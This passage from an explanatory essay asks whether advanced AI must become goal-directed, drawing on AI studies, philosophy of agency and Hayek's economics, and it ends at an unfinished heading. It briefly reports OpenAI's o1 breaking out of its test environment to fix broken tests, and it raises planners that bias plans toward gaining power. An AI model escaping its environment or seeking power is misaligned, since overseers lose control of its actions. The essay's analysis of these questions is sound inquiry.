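The regulator could leave such decisions to a program. Suppose she wants the bank to survive the week and can do nothing, publish a quick look at its accounts, or guarantee all its deposits. The predictor only gives probabilities, but a procedure of five lines can act on them:

1. For each option, ask the predictor how likely the bank is to survive the week if the regulator takes it.
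2. Carry out the option with the highest probability.
3. Record how the depositors react.
4. Include the record in the next set of questions.
5. Return to line 1 until the week is over.

### An added loop

Suppose the predictor gives 70% for doing nothing, 80% for publishing and 95% for a guarantee. The procedure then guarantees the deposits. If a new law required a public vote on every guarantee, and news of the vote would start a run, the predictor might lower its figure for a guarantee to 20%. The procedure would then publish the accounts instead. Because it would act differently if its actions had different effects, the whole system passes the causal test for agency. The predictor is the same program as before. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in line 2 would make the system work against the bank, again without changing the predictor.

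The loop also brings back trade-offs. If guarantees are expensive, line 2, unlike the predictor, needs a rule for how much money an extra percentage point of survival is worth.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents in the same way, in a passage the writer Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both programs first calculate which action would maximise some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software.

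The weak point of this route is that somebody has to add the loop. A regulator who wants only advice can have the program display the three probabilities. If she adds the loop, she can read the loop's goal, restrict its options and switch it off.

The loop may also work badly. Regulators mostly guarantee deposits when a bank is already in trouble, so a predictor that learned from past cases might associate guarantees with failure. It could then predict a low chance of survival even where a guarantee would help. Choosing well requires predicting what an action would cause, and records of what usually accompanies the action may not be enough for that.

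Keeping a person at line 2 makes little difference if she always takes the top option. Gwern gives the example of navigation programs, which don't control any cars but still change traffic patterns, sometimes for the worse, when thousands of drivers follow their suggested routes.

A tool might even propose the loop. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that her resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything, since this may simply be the right answer to the question. But the argument applies only to tools that search for plans. The bank predictor rates the options it receives and can't add a fourth. Even when a tool does propose a plan, a person can always reject it.

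### Training on results

People wrote the goal into the five-line procedure, but training can produce goal-directed behaviour without anyone doing so. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for its results, however it reached them, so it favours any internal process that works, whether a stored list of moves or a search for the best move.

Suppose engineers train leak-finding robots in buildings with ten leaks each. One program repeats a memorised route, which passes all ten leaks in the first building but only one in any other. Another program heads for the loudest pipe it hasn't checked, and finds nine leaks in every building. If the engineers train only in the first building, the memorised route wins, 10 leaks to 9. If they train in ten buildings, the memorised route averages 1.9 leaks per building and the listening program still averages 9. Varied tasks favour the program that adjusts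 its movements to where the leaks are.

AlphaGo changed in a similar way. Gwern recounts that it first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself to win. Where a human would blunder, a program that predicts human moves does well to predict the blunder, while a program that plays to win does well to avoid it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model got past an obstacle that its designers hadn't expected it to deal with, but one incident can't show that training always has this effect.

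Training on results leads to agency only where agency scores better than the alternatives. When the robot trained in only one building, memory was enough. A program that sorts photographs may do as well as possible without considering what happens after it answers, and the human visual system does complicated work without pursuing goals of its own. When training does produce a goal, it may differ from the one the designers intended. If every loud noise in the ten training buildings was a leak, the robot may have learned to look for loud noises, in which case it will go to the fans in the eleventh building rather than to a leak. Bengio's project tries to prevent agency from arising this way by never scoring the predictor on the effects of its answers.

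### What an agent has to know

A system needs knowledge to reach many different goals, however it came to pursue them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as a set of estimates, accurate to within some error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their outcomes in each state never change. It follows a fixed rule without randomness. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching room 304 and then opening the window, and either-or combinations of these. The theorem also assumes that, for every goal with up to n steps, the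 agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An outsider can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 50 steps, the agent's behavior reveals that probability with an error of at most 0.11. With goals of up to 5,000 steps, the error is at most 0.011. If the agent did only 10% as well as possible on those longer goals, the error would still be at most about 0.03. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error for the 50-step agent is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may not know whether the event can happen at all.

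The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An outsider gives the robot an either-or goal: raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. The robot does best by raising the arm paired with the likelier result. It raises its right arm when k is 69, because more than 69 openings is likelier, and its left when k is 70. The outsider can infer a probability of about 70% from where the robot switches, without looking inside it.

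In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error if the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, so that the agent may choose at random and may see only part of its environment. If the agent chooses at random, the proof requires it to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and the outsider's estimates are less accurate.

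The theorem applies only to goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent whose goals concern only the next moment can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also note that a world model may be present in an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't use it to plan.

### Why a world model is not an agent

This theorem does not imply that every good enough predictor is an agent. Richens and colleagues explain that planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, whereas their method works out the world model from a policy and its goals. A world model alone includes neither a goal nor a policy. For example, a perfect model of an office building would be equally useful to a robot trying to deliver parcels and to one trying to prevent their delivery.

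People also use "world model" for very different systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions models that predict how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. A video generator can show a robot delivering a parcel without choosing the images for their effects. Models that predict actions are a step closer to agency, because a machine that carried out the predicted actions would imitate whoever took the original actions.

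The theorem does make the loop look easier to add. With enough computing power, an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined goal without more data, so the better the predictor, the less the other lines of the procedure have to do.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

Language models begin as predictors of text, and developers usually train them further to be useful. This makes them an obvious place to look for goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) proposed a test in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal, and measured it as

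(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower on average, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm possible over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by making full use of its poor measurements.

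Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a model could get a better estimate by measuring again. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks, such as finding the height of one block. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

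Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The score measures only a model's pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be putting little effort into building towers, or its training may have favoured short answers, in which case it was pursuing a different goal quite well. All the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers left out models that reason at length because these often made up the simulation's responses.

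A second experiment shows how hard it is to infer goals from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a target. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or a habit of treating keys as useful. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the model's position and the target's from the values the network computed while running. The map shows what information the model had available, but not which description of its behaviour is right.

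### Whether preferences become more coherent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they preferred. The questions drew on 500 descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The study presented the options in both orders and combined the answers.

A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest, and that larger models also gave more definite answers. They concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense".

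The result is hard to explain if the answers are random, but it shows what models answer when asked, not what they do. A travel guide's ranking of 500 hotels contains no cycles either, yet the guide doesn't act to fill the top hotel. The models may have learned widely shared rankings from human writing. They also had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that they were unable to compare two outcomes. An agent may have good reasons to leave some outcomes unranked, as the example of the robot without an exchange rate showed.

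### Whether long tasks reveal a wrong goal

An AI system can fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these in *The Hot Mess of AI*, using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of variance in a system's error its "error-incoherence". Suppose a robot is meant to stop at a door. If it stops 3 metres past the door every time, its average squared error is 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it stops 3 metres too early half the time and 3 metres too late the other half, the error is again 9, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. If it stops 1 metre past the door half the time and 5 metres past the other half, its average position is 3 metres past. The squared bias is then 9 and the variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about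 0.31.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. When they divided the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the rise wasn't only because hard questions take longer.

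Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as inconsistent or more so, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Variance's share of the error can be misleading, because it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If the error falls from 10 to 2 and the variance from 5 to 1.6, the share rises from 50% to 80%, even though the variance has fallen by about two-thirds. Bias also needn't come from a goal, since a model that has learned something false will repeat it.

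Variance in a system's errors does not rule out a goal either. A delivery robot that always avoids stairs might fail in a different way each day. Its failures look incoherent when judged as attempts to deliver parcels, but they all serve the aim of avoiding stairs. To detect that aim, a researcher would have to guess it and measure the errors against it.

Mazeika and colleagues' result is compatible with this one, because someone can have stable opinions about 500 outcomes and still manage a long project badly. Both studies, like Everitt and colleagues', used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A more direct test of the second route would compare a single model before and after training on results.

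### Competition

People could decline to add loops or to train on results, but their competitors might not. Gwern thinks this makes tools unstable, for two reasons.

Speed is one reason to turn a system without goals into an agent. Suppose a trading program takes a second to choose an order and a person takes a second to approve it. If the program becomes 100 times as fast, the whole process still takes 1.01 seconds. Removing the person brings it down to 0.01 seconds. People may also stop adding anything useful. When chess players and programs first competed in teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Many customers also want a result rather than advice, just as someone who asks for directions usually wants to be at the destination.

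Gwern's other reason is that agents learn and calculate better because they can choose their own data, computations and actions. A system that can select its own examples can pick the ones where its predictions are least certain. One that can control how long it computes can save computation for hard cases.

The gain can be very large. Suppose a pipe 1,024 metres long has one crack, and a test at any point shows whether the crack is to the left or the right. A robot that always tests the middle of the remaining stretch narrows the crack's location to one metre in 10 tests. It would need about 2,000 tests at random points to do equally well on average.

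Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by taking no actions except answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This part of the argument depends on a very broad idea of agency. Repeatedly halving the section of pipe to search is a fixed rule for choosing tests, and a program can follow it without having the goal of getting the crack repaired. Gwern even counts a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine as an action, although the choice affects only the network's own calculation. Designers could give a predictor many of these advantages without giving it plans for the outside world.

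The claim that agents can match any tool also assumes enough training. Gwern accepts that systems with more choices are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. Developers might therefore get most of a system's ability from training it to predict fixed data, and add only a small part that acts. The whole system would still be an agent, but people looking for its goals would have less to inspect.

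Buyers may also prefer limits on what a system does on its own. Few people want a spreadsheet that starts its own projects, and ordinary spreadsheets remain popular. Trading programs act without waiting for approval, but firms tightly restrict what they can do. Drexler expected the narrow services he proposed to outcompete agents commercially, despite the advantages of agency.

Rules can change what competition rewards. If every firm must have a person approve large trades, no firm falls behind by employing one. The rule has to cover everyone who could profit by ignoring it, just as a society without agents would have to deal with any agent that entered it. Gwern agrees that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

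### How far agents have spread

The pressure to give AI systems agency is already visible. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes AI systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. It explains their appeal with the example of a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way.

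They also cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses, 99% of whom were exploring or developing agents. The survey shows that nearly all such developers were paying attention to agents, but not how many businesses rely on them, since exploring an agent may only mean trying one out.

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is among AI's best-known achievements, and Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count it as an agent because it only predicts. So even widespread use of agents wouldn't show that advanced AI has to consist of them.

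Still, they think agency is central to how systems become intelligent, because every action tests an expectation. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input. A game program can lose millions of games without harming anyone, but a program that advises on bank runs can't learn by causing them, because people would be harmed.

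## Whether a thinking being can opt out of agency

People who don't want a system to become an agent can refuse to add a loop or train it on results. Some philosophers argue that a thinking being can't refuse agency for itself in the same way, because refusing is already an action.

Suppose a woman called Mara is tired of making decisions. A clinic offers her an operation after which she would still see, think and hope, but would never again choose to do anything. To decide whether to have it, she weighs the reasons for and against and prepares to act on the better ones. Weighing reasons and acting on them is what agents do, so she seems unable to question agency without using it.

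### The argument from deliberation

Constitutivists developed this argument to explain why some norms apply to everyone. The rules of chess matter only to someone with a reason to play, but the norms of rationality and morality seem to apply to people whether they like it or not. Constitutivists say that these norms follow from what an agent is, and that we can't avoid being agents.

They mean agency in a demanding sense, the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. A dog that takes the shortest path to its food is an agent in the broad sense, because it chooses the path for where it leads, but it doesn't ask whether food is a good enough reason to run.

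Two versions of the argument appeared in 2009, and Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, quotes both. Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution*, called agency "our plight", because choosing not to act is still a choice. David Velleman, in *How We Get Along*, argued that someone who lacks the aim that defines agency isn't reasoning about what to do, and so can't demand reasons for doing it. In premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

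1. To ask whether to remain an agent is to ask for reasons to do one thing rather than another.
2. Asking for such reasons, and being ready to act on the answer, is an exercise of agency.
3. Anyone who exercises agency falls under its standards, such as taking the steps that her aims require.
4. So nobody can ask whether to accept those standards from a position where they don't apply.

Korsgaard and Velleman disagree about what the standards are. Korsgaard thinks a person acts to make herself into a unified agent, while Velleman thinks she acts to make sense to herself. The argument is supposed to work on either view.

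### The shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected to constitutivism by imagining a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to define action. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that its movements aren't actions, it answers that it is happy with "shmactions" and asks why it should be an agent.

The objection relies on a comparison with games. If the building is about to collapse, a chess player may know the correct move and still have no reason to make it, because she should be running for the door. The rules of chess give her reasons only if she has some other reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency are conditional in the same way and can't themselves supply a reason to be an agent. A constitutivist might appeal to some wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents, but we could then imagine a being indifferent to that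 activity too.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that agency differs from chess because it covers everything anyone does on purpose, including playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to give it up. Agency is also closed under reflection, which means that deciding whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency, whereas a chess player can stop playing while she decides whether chess is worth playing.

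A shmagent that argues with philosophers is already giving and asking for reasons, which is the practice it claims not to care about. Ferrero accepts that truly indifferent beings may exist but doesn't think they raise any challenge. If one made sounds exactly like the shmagent's speech, this would matter no more than if a parrot recited it.

Ferrero denies that Mara could stand outside agency and ask whether to enter it, but doesn't claim that agents can't stop being agents. People fall asleep, lose consciousness and die, sometimes on purpose. Mara can question her agency from within, and if she decides on the operation, she still has to act as an agent to book it and turn up.

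Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office a prison. He thinks agency is just as easy to leave, and that people consider leaving it whenever they think about taking a nap, having a general anaesthetic or drinking a third martini. But he agrees with Ferrero on the main point, that questions about what one has reason to do make sense only from an agent's point of view.

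### Whether being stuck with an aim is a reason to follow it

Enoch replies in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) that norms built into agency may be as arbitrary as any desire we happen to have. He describes himself as a grudging patriot: he thinks patriotism is unjustified, but he can't help caring how his country's tennis team does. Being unable to stop caring doesn't settle whether he should care.

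He also denies that the shmagent must be a possible opponent. Suppose someone publishes a paper arguing that nobody should write papers. The author looks foolish, but if the argument is good, everyone who writes papers has a problem. In the same way, a doubt about agency could be a problem for agents even if no one could consistently hold it from outside agency.

Enoch is right that being unable to avoid something isn't a reason in its favour. But the imaginary paper contains an argument against papers, whereas the shmagent only asks for a reason to be an agent. To put agents in the same position as the paper's readers, Enoch would need an argument that agency is unjustified by its own standards.

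Ferrero thought that discovering there is no reason to be an agent would create a paradox, though he never claimed that agents are bound to find such a reason. If Mara learned that nobody ever has any reason to be an agent, she should immediately stop responding to reasons, including the one she had just discovered. But any step she took to stop would be a response to that reason. An ordinary decision to have the operation involves no paradox, because she can follow her reasons until she is anaesthetised.

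Constitutivists haven't settled how much the argument proves. Ferrero later called the basic constitutivist move "too simple", even when combined with inescapability. *Constitutivism's Plight* rejects three kinds of inescapability as explanations of why norms have force, but finds that a version of the "plight" idea might work. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. In *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, Hanson (2025) instead treats a kind of escapability as a hallmark of constitutive norms.

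This dispute is about where norms get their authority. Even if the constitutivists are right, their conclusion applies only to beings that ask what to do, and a future intelligence may not be one of them.

### Minds that never ask, and agents that leave

A mind could reason a great deal without considering what to do. For example, the program that estimates whether a door is open does not have to choose an action. A defender of the argument might answer that any serious thinker has to decide what to think about next, but a predictor can take its questions from other people, in whatever order they arrive. The objection is a good one for a mind that chooses its own questions because the answers will be useful, since that mind is selecting mental actions for their results.

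The argument also allows agents to turn themselves into something else. Ferrero mentions the philosopher Galen Strawson's "weather-watcher", a being that observes the world but can't act on it. Ferrero says some agents might find such a life attractive and deliberately try to bring it about. This is more or less what the clinic offers Mara. He also mentions the "wanton", a lesser kind of agent that acts on its desires without asking whether it should. An agent that became a wanton would escape agency only in the demanding sense.

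Agents could also build successors that aren't agents. Designing such a machine takes agency, but the machine need not have any, just as a clock doesn't need its maker's ability to plan. A civilisation of agents could in principle hand everything over to such machines.

Regaining agency might be harder than giving it up. Ferrero points out that nobody becomes an agent by deciding to, because an agent is the product of that change and can't have started it. After the operation, Mara couldn't choose to reverse it, and a civilisation that had given up agency everywhere couldn't choose to restore it. Agency might still return without anyone deciding that it should, just as it first arose through evolution.

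The operation also wouldn't give Mara everything she wanted. If she hoped for rain on the garden and a dry afternoon for a wedding on the same lawn, she couldn't have both. She would no longer have options to compare, so the people looking after her would have to make any trade-offs.

### What unlimited power would change

Another way to ask whether a mind needs agency is to ask what agency is for. Ferrero (2022) connects how people act over time to the limits on their power, in *Introduction to Part 7* of a handbook on the philosophy of agency and in a later chapter. People can't achieve most of their goals by a "god-like 'fiat'". They also can't act directly on the distant future, so they have to affect it through what they do now or rely on what they will do later.

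Building a house illustrates both limits. The builder has to lay the foundations before she puts on the roof, and she has to fit her work around the weather, the supply of timber and her own need for sleep. A plan puts the steps in order, saves her from reconsidering the whole project every morning, and helps her resist the temptation to give up halfway.

If we remove a builder's limits one at a time, different parts of her agency become unnecessary. If she were immortal, she wouldn't have to worry about dying before she finished, but she would still have to lay the foundations first. If she could think instantly and without effort, she could work everything out again each morning and would have less need to decide in advance. If she were immune to temptation, she wouldn't need resolutions. But as long as she can't act at a distance, she has to build the house in steps.

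A being that could create a house instantly would need no intermediate steps, but it might still be an agent. Suppose there is room for either a large house or a smaller one with a garden. If the being creates the smaller one because it wants the garden, it has selected an action for its outcome and given up a larger house. Unlimited power over how to get things done therefore removes the need to plan but not the need to choose. A being would have nothing to choose only if its wishes came true without any action.

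Some things are also impossible to get by fiat. Ferrero distinguishes telic actions, which aim at an end point, from atelic ones, which don't. Building a house is telic, since someone who is building a house hasn't yet built it. Walking is atelic, since someone who is walking has already walked. People value many atelic activities for their own sake, such as a conversation or a walk with a friend. They may also value a telic action itself, such as building a house, as well as its result.

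A being that wanted a good conversation could create a record or a memory of one, but it would need to take part to have the conversation. It would then have a use for agency that doesn't come from a lack of power. A being that cared only about finished results would not have this reason to do anything slowly.

### Agency without a finish line

Friendship has no end point, and friends may keep changing their minds about what they want from it. Millgram's *Bounded Agency* (2019) defends an account of agency that allows for such cases. For Millgram, agents are things that stay on course. Wind or a group of children may stop a ball he kicks across a parking lot towards his car, but if he walks to the car himself, he leans into the wind and goes round the children.

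A person can stay on course without a goal, which Millgram defines as a finish line that someone can reach. A politician who serves her constituents for thirty years will replace most of her goals, and probably some of her principles. Her idea of what it means to serve them will also change, and she will never finish serving them. Millgram says that she has a mission rather than a goal. Another of his examples is a friend with an endless list of urgent tasks, who needs determination to keep one day a week free of them.

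Agents of this kind still face trade-offs, according to Millgram, because the resources that keep them on course are expensive. What helps in one environment can also do harm in another. Physical fitness gets the hero of an adventure film to the finish line, but in a war with mass conscription it gets people sent to the trenches. He makes the same point about three ways in which an agent might work:

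- An agent driven by goals is lost when its goals stop making sense, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy.
- An agent driven by plans does well in an orderly society but badly in a collapsing state, where planning is futile.
- An agent driven by feedback does more of whatever is going well, so it can find new goals when the old ones lapse. But a drug that acts directly on its feelings can trap it in addiction, a danger that wouldn't affect the other two.

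An agent that could switch between these designs might seem to avoid the problem. Suppose planning scores 9 in an orderly country and 2 in a collapsing one, while following feedback scores 5 and 6. Neither design gets the best score in both countries, but an agent that recognised which country it was in and could switch without loss would score 9 and 6. Millgram accepts that people sometimes switch, as when a researcher becomes a dean and has to make decisions in a new way.

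He doubts that we can make sense of an agent that could do this in every possible environment. An agent sticks to its mission because it has a stake in the mission, and that stake depends on the agent's design. His example is the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. Zelig would have to fit in out of fear in a hostile society, but out of enthusiasm for its ideals in a newly founded kibbutz. If his reasons change that much, it isn't clear that he still has the same mission.

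A robot could preserve its mission while changing its design if it followed a fixed rule, such as always switching to the design that would find the most leaks. This seems coherent, so Millgram's argument doesn't rule out every agent that adapts very widely. But the rule would itself be part of the robot's design, and misleading evidence from the environment could make the robot switch at the wrong time.

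A mind without goals in Millgram's sense may therefore still be an agent in the broad sense. The politician chooses her actions for their effects, even though she keeps revising what she is trying to achieve. If her town can afford either a bridge or a hospital this year, she has to give one up, and she can't recover the money by changing her mind next year.

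## Societies without a ruling agent, or without agents

The politician had to choose between a bridge and a hospital because her town had one budget. Nobody decides how much of the world's steel goes into bridges and how much into hospitals, but it still gets allocated. A society can therefore deal with trade-offs without a ruling agent, as long as it contains many smaller agents. It is less clear whether a society could do so with no agents at all.

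### A market without a common goal

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1982) distinguished an economy from a "catallaxy". He used "economy" strictly, for something like a household or a company, which divides its means among its ends according to a single plan. A country's market is a catallaxy, a network of many such economies with no shared plan or common ranking of ends. Hayek took the name from a Greek verb that meant both "to exchange" and "to change from enemy into friend". People who trade don't have to agree on what is worth doing. They only need to accept rules about property, contracts and harm to others. The more their needs differ, the more likely they are to gain from a trade.

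Hayek (1945) had already explained how people coordinate in such an order in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The facts that matter are scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows of a half-empty steamer. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it. Most never learn why the price rose, and they would do the same if the cause were a new use for tin.

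Suppose three manufacturers each want a tonne of tin a month. The solder maker would pay up to 50 for it, the can maker 30 and the toymaker 20. If three tonnes come to market, the price has to be 20 or less for all of it to sell. If a mine closes and only two tonnes arrive, the price rises to between 20 and 30, and the toymaker switches to plastic without anyone having judged that cans matter more than toys.

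Hayek thought that even a single mind in charge of everything would need numbers like prices. It would have to give each resource an index of how much that resource mattered to the whole plan, and adjust quantities one at a time. A price acts as an exchange rate between goals, but it doesn't express any one person's ranking of them.

If all producers adjust to the same prices, any two materials can replace each other at the same rate in every use. Society then reaches what Hayek called the horizon of catallactic possibilities, which is a Pareto front for goods. Without a common ranking, nobody can say which point on that front is best. Which point society reaches depends on demand, and so on people's incomes, which in turn depend on prices. If the toymaker's customers became rich and the solder maker's became poor, the toymaker might offer 60 and the solder maker only 25. The same two tonnes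 would then go into toys and cans.

Critics have long argued that this makes it circular to praise markets for meeting demand, since markets help determine whose demand counts. Hayek accepted the circularity but denied that a free society needs a common scale to judge its results. He thought policy should improve the chances of a person picked at random. This answers the critics on whether a market needs a ruler. But it gives the solder maker's customers no reason to think that their needs came first, and Hayek himself said that a market doesn't guarantee this. His claim that everyone's chances improve in the long run is a prediction about how markets work, and the existence of the front doesn't prove it. Prices also leave out some trade-offs, as when a factory's smoke harms neighbours who have no way to charge for it.

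In a market, each buyer decides her own trade-offs, and the overall balance between toys and cans emerges without anyone choosing it.

### When a group has to give one answer

Hayek's market relies on courts to rule on who owns what and who has broken a contract. A court with several judges can't leave the result to separate bargains, because it has to give one verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use an example in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q):

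| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the court would rule that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable.

List and Pettit proved that no other voting rule can solve the problem while working for every combination of consistent views, giving all members equal weight and treating all questions alike. For each claim, they require the group to accept either the claim or its negation, but not both. The group must also accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

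The proof for three judges is short. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant isn't liable" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats judges and questions alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent. Rejecting them is also inconsistent, because the court would then hold the defendant liable while denying that there was a contract, which liability requires.

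Whether the defendant is liable depends on which condition the court gives up. If the court votes only on the contract and the breach and derives the rest from those votes, he is liable. If it gives one judge the final say, the verdict depends on which judge it picks. It could also leave some questions open and accept only claims with more than two-thirds support, which is enough to prevent contradictions among three linked questions. But no claim in the table has the support of all three judges, so the court would decide nothing.

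The problem doesn't arise if the judges' views are similar enough. Suppose the judges can sit in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes sits on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of judges, the one in the middle is then always in the majority, so the court's views match hers and are consistent. No such seating order exists for the three judges in the table.

By the definition used so far, this is a trade-off between being consistent and being responsive to members. It is unusual because it doesn't come from a shortage of anything. Judges with unlimited time and money would still face it if they disagreed in this pattern.

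A group that puts consistency first can end up with a view that none of its members holds. List and Pettit describe three employees who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can all bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the company decides by voting on the conditions, it will buy the guard.

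An organisation needs consistency to pursue a plan over time. A party that votes for lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June has to take both into account when it considers other spending in September. This is a good reason to treat some organisations as agents in their own right. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, similarly say that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control.

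A market avoids the judges' problem because it doesn't require a collective verdict. The makers of cans and toys can hold contradictory views about the future of tin, and each can act on its own view. But if people dislike the overall result, they have nobody to ask to reconsider it, whereas the employees can call another meeting.

### Parts that are less than agents

The members of these societies are people, who are already agents. A society might also consist of parts that form an agent only when combined.

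An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. A human has all four, but people often rely on other people or institutions for some of them. Someone asking a coach for advice describes her situation and goals, and the coach supplies only the planning. A company's board supplies both planning and an understanding of the market, while the company's legal form supplies the goal of making money for shareholders. An employee who builds a website from a brief plans the details and does the work without knowing why the company wants the site. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the understanding, planning and action, while the goals come from the patient's wishes.

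AI could make such divisions more complete. The goal might be written in a document, while one program describes the situation, another plans and a third acts, with a scaffold passing messages between them. Drexler's services would fit this pattern, and so does the bank predictor in its five-line loop.

Planning for a goal doesn't require having the goal. A homeowner can work out how to burgle her own house to find the weak locks. The practical difficulty is checking that a planner has no goal of its own that biases its plans. A planner that never suggests anything illegal is biased, but that bias is much less worrying than one that steers every plan towards giving the planner more power.

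The parts may also work less well when separated. The information an agent needs depends on its goal, and getting that information often requires action, such as opening a pipe to look inside. A program that describes the situation without knowing the goal may therefore describe the wrong things. Large bureaucracies, where one office collects the facts and another uses them, already have this problem.

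Dividing an agent this way can also leave its trade-offs to a part that was never meant to make them. For example, a will might ask the executors to keep the family house and to treat three children equally. If the house is nearly all the dead man owned, the executors can't do both, and they can't ask him which mattered more. They had agreed to plan and act, but now they also have to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. A written goal for a machine will have similar gaps, and the program that does the planning will fill them.

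### Looking up instead of working out

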